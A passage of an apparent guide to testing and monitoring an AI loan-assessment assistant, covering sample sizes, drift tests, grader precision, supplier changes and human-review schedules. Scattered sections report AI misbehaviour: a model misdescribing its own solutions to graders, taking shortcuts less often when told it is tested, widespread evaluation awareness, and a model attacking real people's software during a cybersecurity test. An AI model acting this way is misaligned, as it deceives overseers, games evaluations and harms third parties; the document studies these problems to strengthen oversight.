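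A cautious lender would block a release unless its results rule out a one-point rise in the overturn rate. With 3,000 cases per release, that means fewer than 10 extra overturned recommendations. This gate passes a release with a true overturn rate of 3% only about 5% of the time, but it also blocks roughly one in five releases that are just as good as the old one. A result of 15 extra cases would pass the ordinary gate and fail the cautious one. The cautious gate is better for loan decisions because wrongly blocking a release delays the lender, while a bad release affects hundreds of people a day.

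The formula assumes that each release processes its own random sample. When both process the same applications, the difficult ones tend to cause trouble for both, and much of the chance variation cancels out. Only cases in which exactly one release fails affect the comparison. If b is the share in which only the old release fails and c the share in which only the new one does, the lender needs

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [b + c − (c − b)²] / (c − b)²

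If half of the old release's failures recur in the new one, b is 1%, c is 2%, and about 1,850 cases are enough. If the two releases fail independently, the lender again needs 3,010 cases. It doesn't know b and c in advance, so it should plan for 3,000 cases unless a pilot shows that the failures overlap.

Pairing saves even more of the reviewers' time. Checking 6,000 recommendations at five minutes each would take 500 hours. In a paired test, reviewers can skip every case in which both releases made the same recommendation for the same reason, because any verdict would apply to both. If the releases disagree on 5% of 1,850 cases, about 90 remain, and checking both recommendations in each would take roughly 15 hours. Reviewers should not know which release made which recommendation. Skipping the matching cases means the test measures only the difference between the releases, so the lender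 still has to check a random sample in full to get the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires.

If the model got the income wrong in 1% of applications with several jobs, the chance of seeing no errors in the 300 such applications would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no errors therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely. In general, no errors in n cases gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the error rate.

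### What a usable result states

The lender can store each result with the following entries. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Item | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Release hash | New `e215b8`, old `a40c7d` | Identifies the product that the score describes |
| Test set and version | Set 7: 3,000 applications from July and August, with a hash of the set | An easier set can make a release look better |
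| Prompts and tools | Production system prompt; stored credit-file replies in place of live lookups | Tests often use stand-ins |
| Number of runs | One per case and release | A single run can be lucky |
| Grader | Two reviewers who do not know the release; a third settles disagreements | Stricter graders can make a release look worse |
| Uncertainty | 8 more overturned recommendations than the old release; 95% upper limit 22 | Shows what the test could not rule out |
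| Date | September 14 to 16 | The supplier may have changed the model since |
| Safeguards | Input filter v9 and output filter v4, both on | Filters can change the answer |

The uncertainty entry assumes that reviewers overturned only the new release's recommendation in 41 cases and only the old release's in 33. The difference is 8, its standard deviation is about √74 = 8.6, and the upper limit is 8 + 1.645 × 8.6, or 22. This is below 30 cases, which would be one percentage point, so the release passes the cautious gate. The true rise could still be as high as 0.7 points, or almost 150 more overturned recommendations a day, which a "pass" alone would not show.

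Running the same 1,000 applications three times gives less information than running 3,000 different applications once, because any unusual applications are repeated in each run. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how often the same applicant would get a different recommendation.

Many companies use another language model as the grader. It works much faster than people, but it has versions and faults of its own, and people can also be wrong about its faults. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which the graders accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. Fable's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the graders, but a closer look showed that Fable had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. The lender should have people check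 a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including the cases it passed.

### When a result stops applying

By default, a new release hash should invalidate every earlier result. The lender may carry a result over if it records why the change cannot affect that result. For example, a new letter template does not affect how the model reads payslips.

Teams that retest only after a change of model will miss problems that appear while the model stays the same. The chatbot that Paul and Nandy audited drew on 84,000 documents, and its operators rebuilt the search index every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds coincided with a rise in made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The increase, from 16 answers to about 35, was more than chance would normally produce. The operators ran no new assessment because the model's weights had not changed. They also edited the prompt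 three times in eight weeks and kept every version, but none of the edits triggered a review.

Paul and Nandy's remedy is to compare hashes automatically and rerun the robustness tests within four hours when the documents or the prompt change. Their full set of pre-release checks took about 45 minutes. They found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. This evidence comes from only two systems, and the thresholds still depend on expert judgement. But a hash comparison takes so little effort that the lender needs little evidence to justify it.

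Changing a model's safeguards can also invalidate an earlier result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which only vetted users can reach directly, has more permissive ones. A score for Mythos in these areas therefore does not show what an ordinary Fable user would get. Testers sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations. These tests estimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, while tests with safeguards on estimate what users will normally encounter. Both are useful as long as the tester records whether the safeguards were on.

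The interface matters too, as a dispute before the 2026 US midterm elections showed. In October the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, says that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

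Anthropic objected that the testers had done some of the testing through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

This reply makes it less likely that the interface explains Claude's high error rate, but outsiders cannot rule it out without knowing how many questions were asked and how large any difference was. Even if Anthropic is right, the result still holds for people who use Claude through products built on the API. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions to improve its answers to people who ask how to vote, so the web version may have become a different release.

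Organisers of a similar test in 2024 had already warned in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as web chatbots. An interface can also change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search began to replace written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026, while the researchers were still collecting answers. The lender can avoid most of these problems by sending its test applications through the same interface, filters and code as real ones.

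### Models that recognise tests

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, for instance because the documents look artificial or the scenario includes an obvious temptation. If it then behaves better than usual, its score will overstate how well it normally behaves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This kind of evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, especially when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

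The figure makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence. On the worst assumption, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 4% of cases where it had no such suspicion are informative, or 120 in a set of 3,000. No failures in 3,000 cases would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, but with 120 cases it is 2.5%. The figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. It also does not show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks as well, the suspicion could hardly explain a difference between tests and practice.

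Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

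cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. The company reviewed transcripts from its automated behaviour tests with tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of them it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because readers cannot correct a score without that information.

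AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a cybersecurity test. In reruns, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised the test.

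Most of the lender's tests are less exposed to the problem, because the model has little incentive to read a payslip differently in a test. They will still be more reliable if they use real past applications instead of invented ones. The lender can also repeat peralice's experiment by running several hundred cases twice, once with a line announcing a test. If the recommendations differ more between these two runs than between identical runs, the lender should give its test scores less weight and rely more on measurements from live traffic.

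### Forms of publication

Developers publish results in several forms, which suit different readers.

| Form | Main readers | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Researchers and business customers | With each model release | Describes the model, while customers use a product built on it |
| Risk report | Regulators, researchers and the company's board | Every few months | Often depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see |
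| Dashboard | Customers' engineers | Continuously | New figures replace old ones, and the company chooses what to show |
| Customer summary | Buyers and the people whom decisions affect | With each product release | Leaves out most of the method |

Developers publish a model's evaluation results and known risks in a system card. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company issues a system card with each model, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports on model behaviour in between.

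A risk report can cover what happened after release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out an argument claim by claim and lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also discloses an operational failure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report. A system card describing pre-release tests would probably not reveal such a failure.

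The lender needs a detailed record for auditors and a short summary for applicants. The summary could state that the lender tested the current version on 3,000 past applications in September, that reviewers disagreed with about 2 in 100 recommendations, and that the test included few people with income from abroad. If the lender adds a dashboard, it should archive each day's figures with the release hash so that people can later check what customers saw.

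### How much developers disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published that December, is one of two academic indexes that count what companies publish. It scored 13 developers on 100 points. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. The researchers changed some criteria and the set of companies between editions, so the fall does not prove that each developer became more secretive. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is more informative because it shows that a company can disclose far more than most do.

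The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 agents already in use. It found no published results from the developers' own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. Developers may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. The index is also several model generations old. But a lender considering one of these agents would usually have had to ask the vendor for results or run its own tests.

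### The case for withholding results

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Developers may also train later models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then lose their meaning. Privacy is a further reason for the lender, whose test cases are real people's loan applications.

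The usual objection to withholding material is that the company decides what to withhold and has a stake in that decision. A reader who sees only favourable results can't tell whether there were any others. This is a strong argument against withholding results, but a weaker argument against withholding test questions or attack methods. The lender can publish its scores, sample sizes, graders and failed thresholds while keeping the applications and the planted instructions private. It can also publish a hash of the test set before testing and later show the set to an auditor, who can confirm that nobody replaced the difficult cases.

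When evidence has to stay secret, someone outside the company should see it and be free to report that parts are missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

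### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because serious problems can arise while a company uses a model internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model that recognises tests can look safer than it is. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but several incidents in 2026 did occur during development, before any final test could have caught them.

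In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

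The new access seems to have made a difference. In its September 1 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up its research in line with existing trends, and said METR's external testing was consistent with this assessment. In November, after seeing far more internal information, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Two more months of data may explain part of the difference between the September and November assessments, but not METR's criticism of the August report.

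Texts by outside evaluators vary in independence. METR (2026) also contributed a summary to the Mythos 5.2 system card, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR approved it. The findings dated from September 23, relied on API access and some information from the company, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR states all of this at the top, so readers can judge how far the findings apply to the model Anthropic released in November.

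OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain the limits of its access publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

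OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the pledge unfulfilled. That seems right, judging by the published terms. A six-week review of agreed material can establish whether particular tests are sound, but is less likely to find a problem that nobody at OpenAI thought to include.

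The lender is too small to interest METR, but it can write similar terms into its contract with an ordinary auditor. The contract should let the auditor see failed runs and overridden gates as well as the final scores, and choose some test cases itself. The lender may redact applicants' data and attack methods, and it may ask to delay publication briefly while it fixes a vulnerability. The contract should cap that delay and let the auditor state publicly what the lender withheld and whether the conclusions depend on it.

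## Monitoring behaviour in production

An auditor's findings apply to the release the auditor saw, under the conditions at the time. Afterwards the mix of applicants changes, the supplier replaces servers, and reviewers get used to the assistant, so the same release can perform worse without anyone editing it. The lender needs monitoring to notice this, and the AI Act also requires post-market monitoring.

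### Choosing what to watch

In their NIST study, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The lender can use them as a checklist.

| Category | What the lender could measure | Difficulties that the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of recommendations overturned, errors in income figures | Few reliable reference answers, no agreed baselines or thresholds |
| Operational | Response times, failed tool calls, missing traces | Logs scattered across several systems |
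| Human factors | Reviewers' time per case, payslips opened, complaints | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Instructions planted in documents, unusual access to traces | Models that may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Whether every filter ran and every model was an approved one | Rules that change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Approval rates by region and age group over a year | No agreed measures, and harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

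The study draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, but the reported total is over 250, including about 200 from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers may have neglected the subject.

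This method is good at collecting difficulties but cannot measure how common they are, and the material predates most of today's agents. Participants said it was often unclear even what to monitor and what to do about an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, lists how often to monitor as an open question.

### Service metrics and drift tests

Service metrics include response times, error rates, costs and the number of requests. They are quick and inexpensive to collect, but a misread payslip doesn't affect any of them. They are more useful for detecting that a component has stopped running. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and counting filter decisions is a good safeguard against that kind of failure. The lender should see 20,000 input-filter events and 20,000 output-filter events a day. If either count falls behind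 the number of applications, a monitor can raise an alert within minutes.

Drift tests compare recent inputs or outputs with a baseline. Credit-risk teams have long used the population stability index (PSI), which divides a quantity into bands and compares each band's share:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is a band's share in the baseline and aᵢ its share now. Suppose the lender applies the formula to net monthly income.

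| Income band | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,500 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| €1,500 to €2,999 | 45% | 40% | −0.05 × ln(0.889) = 0.006 |
| €3,000 to €4,499 | 25% | 18% | −0.07 × ln(0.72) = 0.023 |
| €4,500 and over | 10% | 7% | −0.03 × ln(0.7) = 0.011 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.124 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a large change. A PSI of 0.124 falls between the two, and somebody should find out what caused it. The lender may have advertised to students, or the assistant may have begun to leave out second incomes. To tell which, the lender can calculate the PSI twice, once with the income applicants state on the form and once with the income the assistant takes from their payslips. If only the assistant's figures have shifted, the assistant is the more likely cause.

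The usual PSI limits are not adjusted for sample size. For a branch with 50 applications a day, chance alone would push a four-band PSI above 0.1 on roughly one day in six, so the lender should pool several weeks of that branch's data. The index also barely changes when a fault is rare. If the assistant normally approves 60% of applications, declines 30% and refers 10%, and a fault turns 20 approvals a day into declines, the PSI of its recommendations rises by about 0.000005.

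The overturn rate is the best substitute available within a day for measuring accuracy directly. Direct measurement would be better, but the correct answers often arrive late or never. The lender may wait up to 36 months to learn whether an approved applicant repaid the loan, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. With 400 overturned recommendations out of 20,000 a day, chance produces a standard deviation of about 20, so an upper limit of three standard deviations is 460. A jump to 600 would exceed that limit on the first day. A sustained rise to 440 would usually stay below it, but would clearly exceed the limit of 422 for a seven-day average. Daily counts vary by more than chance, for example between Mondays and Fridays, so the lender should check both limits against its own history.

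### Fixed questions on a schedule

To rule out a change in the applicants, the lender can run the same 200 stored applications every night and compare the results with known answers. This adds 1% to the day's volume. If the results get worse while the release hash stays the same, the cause is probably the supplier or a part of the release that the manifest doesn't list.

A fixed set of questions can miss a fault that affects only some requests. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025, there is a 20% chance that none of 200 independent requests will be affected (0.992²⁰⁰). Requests sent at night may also miss faults that occur only under heavy load. The lender should spread the questions over the day and send them through the same route as real applications. It also has to replace some of the questions now and then, because last year's applications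 contain no examples of this year's new payslip format.

### Automatic graders and written reasoning

A language model can grade both release tests and live recommendations. Unlike human reviewers, it can compare the income figure with the payslips in all 20,000 cases. But it may make the same mistakes as the assistant, especially if both use the same model. A grader from another supplier reduces this risk. Where the task is simple enough, a calculator that adds up the payslips reduces it further.

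Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A sentence such as "the second payslip is probably a duplicate" would immediately explain a wrong income figure. But this method depends on the model writing down what actually drives its behaviour. AISI's December 2026 report and peralice's test of Claude Fable 5.2 both suggest that this can be harder to rely on with newer models.

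Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its behaviour easy to follow, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax". The lender can't impose that choice on its supplier. It can review cases where the model's reasoning looks suspicious, without skipping others just because the reasoning looks innocent, and base its main alerts on figures and actions that other software can check.

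### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of the lender's 20,000 daily cases, or 20 cases. A grader catches 95% of faulty cases and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

- Real faults flagged: 95% of 20 = 19
- Sound cases flagged: 1% of 19,980, or about 200
- Total alerts: about 219
- Precision, the share of alerts that are real: 19 / 219 = 8.7%

Someone who hears that the grader is "95% accurate" would probably not expect 91% of its alerts to be wrong. The grader has so many more sound cases than faulty ones to judge that even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. With f as the share of cases that are faulty, s as the share of faults caught and w as the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, the general formula is

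precision = f × s / [f × s + (1 − f) × w]

For a fault that affects 2% of cases, the same grader would have a precision of 66%.

Alerts with a precision of 8.7% are still useful, because reviewers who check them find one fault in every 11 or 12 cases, compared with one in every 1,000 if they checked cases at random. At five minutes per case, checking 219 alerts a day takes about 18 hours, which is enough work for two to three people. If the lender assigns only one person, who can check 96 alerts in eight hours, that person will find about eight of the 19 faults, or more if the grader ranks its alerts well.

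Most graders produce a score, so the lender can choose the minimum score that triggers an alert. The figures below for the strict and lenient settings are illustrative.

| Setting | Faults caught | Sound cases flagged | Alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70%, or 14 | 0.1%, or 20 | 34 | 41% | 3 hours |
| Medium | 95%, or 19 | 1%, or 200 | 219 | 8.7% | 18 hours |
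| Lenient | 99%, or 19.8 | 5%, or 999 | 1,019 | 1.9% | 85 hours |

Moving from the strict to the medium setting finds five more faults but takes about 15 more hours, or three hours per fault. Moving from medium to lenient takes 83 hours for each additional fault. The medium setting is a reasonable choice when a fault means a wrongly refused loan. The lenient setting would make sense only if a single missed fault could do far more damage, and even then the reviewers might stop taking the alerts seriously.

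A second check can remove many false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 37 alerts remain, and 17 of them are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.

The lender can use the same numbers to decide when to call an engineer. The daily number of alerts is a poor signal, because it varies by about 15 from day to day and would rise by only 19 if the fault doubled. The daily number of confirmed faults is a much better signal. It normally averages 19 and reaches 33 or more by chance less than once a year. If the fault doubled, reviewers would confirm about 38 a day, and the count would reach 33 on roughly four days out of five.

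| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One alert | The software holds the letter until a reviewer has compared the figures with the payslips |
| One confirmed fault | The reviewer corrects the case and searches the past week for others with the same cause |
| 33 confirmed faults in a day, or more than 460 overturned recommendations | The engineer on duty checks what changed and informs the manager who can order a rollback |
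| Alerts that nobody has checked after one working day | The manager adds reviewers or chooses a stricter setting, and records the decision |

### Complaints and random samples

Complaints come late and from only some of the people affected. The applicant in case LN-20417 complained after five months. People the assistant wrongly approved have little reason to complain, and a rejected applicant who never sees the income figure cannot notice that it is wrong. Participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The lender should still read complaints every day, because they can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. It could also state the income figure in every refusal letter, which would let applicants catch a misread payslip.

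To estimate how common a fault is, the lender needs people to check a random sample of cases, including those without alerts. Checking 1% of cases, or 200 a day, takes about 17 hours of work each day. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain about one faulty case every five days, or six a month. Six faults in 6,000 cases put the true rate between about 0.04% and 0.22%, so a monthly sample can detect a large increase but not a small one.

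A daily sample of 200 cases is too small to confirm that the grader catches 95% of faults. The grader misses one fault a day among about 19,800 cases without an alert, so the sample would include a missed fault only about once in 99 days. Planting known faults is more practical. If the lender adds 200 altered copies of old cases to the grader's queue and the grader catches 190, the true catch rate is probably between 91% and 97% for faults of that kind.

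### Analysing conversations without reading them

A chatbot with millions of users produces too many conversations for staff to read, and reading them would intrude on users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes one solution, an Anthropic system of the same name. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and a description for each group. The system drops groups that are too small, and another model checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has used it to find a network of accounts that generated spam for search engines. The individual conversations in such a network may not look suspicious.

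Anthropic's Economic Index has used Clio since 2025 to study which work tasks people bring to Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort ChatGPT messages, so that no researcher had to read them. *Urania* (Liu et al., 2025) added differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Clio relies on instructions, minimum group sizes and checks by a model, which do not guarantee such a limit.

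Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers acknowledge several limits. Clio cannot establish what a user intended, its findings may not apply to other products, and more privacy means less detail. The loss of detail matters most for rare faults. If the lender used such a system with a minimum group size of 50, its 20 faulty cases a day would not appear in a daily report. They might appear in a report covering three days, if the software put them in the same group. The system would be more useful to the lender for grouping complaints and reviewers' comments, where people have already described what went wrong.

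### The three faults in Claude

The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 got past several of these methods. Anthropic gives the following dates and affected traffic.

| Fault | Start | Traffic affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers for very long inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | Fix from September 4, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
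| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | August 25 | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and to Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| The software dropped the most probable token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

Misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. As a result, some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. Exposure also depended on where customers bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's,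 and neither service had the other two faults.

The third fault was the hardest to find. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. Whether this fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

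Before the faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It now says it depended too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of test questions, but fails 30% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall failure rate rises to only 10.16%. By the sample-size formula for release tests, engineers would need about 440,000 questions both before and after the change to detect that rise reliably. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, they would need about 1,240 each time. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 47 questions for each. These failure rates are invented, but the example strongly supports recording the server type with every result and comparing the groups.

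Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers can detect some faults without general access. Software that counted how many English questions received answers containing Thai characters, and reported only the total, would have revealed the second fault. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that separate working from broken versions more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. For the third fault, it switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

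Customers could not rely on the supplier's public notices. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found the causes, had deployed mitigations and saw no ongoing issues. According to the later account, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until September 16, and it was still incomplete on Amazon's service when that account appeared.

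The company's 2026 account of the faults in Claude Code describes a similar delay, in which the company took 34 days to restore the default reasoning effort. A lender that uses either product would benefit from keeping its own measurements.

### Detecting a change in the supplier's model

The lender can test whether the model behind an unchanged name still gives the same distribution of answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin use a two-sample test to compare a set of answers from a reference copy with a set from the supplier. If answers from different sets are less alike than answers from the same set, by more than random reshuffling would produce, the models differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77%. In 2024 the team applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models,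 and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

That study needed a trusted copy of the model. The lender has none, but it can use as its reference the answers the supplier's model gave on the day the lender tested its own release. If the supplier returns token probabilities, the hourly check by Chauvin and colleagues is cheaper and more sensitive. If it doesn't, the 2026 paper *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a check that uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change in the model can then visibly change how often each token appears.

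Suppose the lender finds a prompt to which the model answers "A" in 208 of 400 runs, or 52%. A month later, the count is 256, or 64%. The difference is 12 percentage points and its standard error is

√(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) = 3.5 points

where 0.58 is the average of the two rates. The difference is 3.4 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 1,700 comparisons. A prompt to which the model answers "A" 99.9% of the time would probably have revealed nothing.

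The lender should collect the reference answers over several days and at different hours, so that ordinary variation between servers doesn't look like a new model. A positive result is a reason to rerun the release tests and ask the supplier what changed, but it doesn't mean that loan recommendations have become worse. A negative result doesn't rule out a rare fault, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would change only about three of the 400 answers.

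### How far to loosen human review

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. The state approved a schedule that reduces physician review over three stages (Leib, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. The system then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with all cases that involve a side effect or an escalation. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

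The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring it. The state receives monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. KSL also describes the second stage as covering about the next 500 patients, but Leib's wording suggests 400.

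The calculations in the table use a value of 400 and assume one prescription per patient, 1,000 prescriptions a month in the final stage, and that physicians recognise every error they see.

| Period | Cases reviewed | Upper limit on the error rate if reviewers find no errors | Chance of seeing an error if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 39% |
| Next 400 patients | 400 | 0.75% | 87% |
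| One month of 10% samples | 100 | 3% | 39% |
| Nine months of 10% samples | 900 | 0.33% | 99% |

The final stage is adequate for estimating an error rate over most of a year, but it does little to protect individual patients. At an error rate of 0.5%, the system would make 45 errors in 9,000 prescriptions, and about 40 of them would fall outside the sample. Physicians would see those only if the patient reported a problem.

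The requirement of 95% agreement is also less strict than it sounds when it is measured on 100 cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 91% would still pass about one time in ten, while one with a rate of exactly 95% would fail almost four times in ten. A rate of 91% is realistic, since physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months of another Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians worked for the company and the sample was small, so the state has begun its own review. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a longer schedule for a third project, which also renews prescriptions and reports monthly to the state. The first 250 requests are reviewed before completion, the next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and random samples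 are reviewed monthly from then on. No errors in 250 cases would give an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate.

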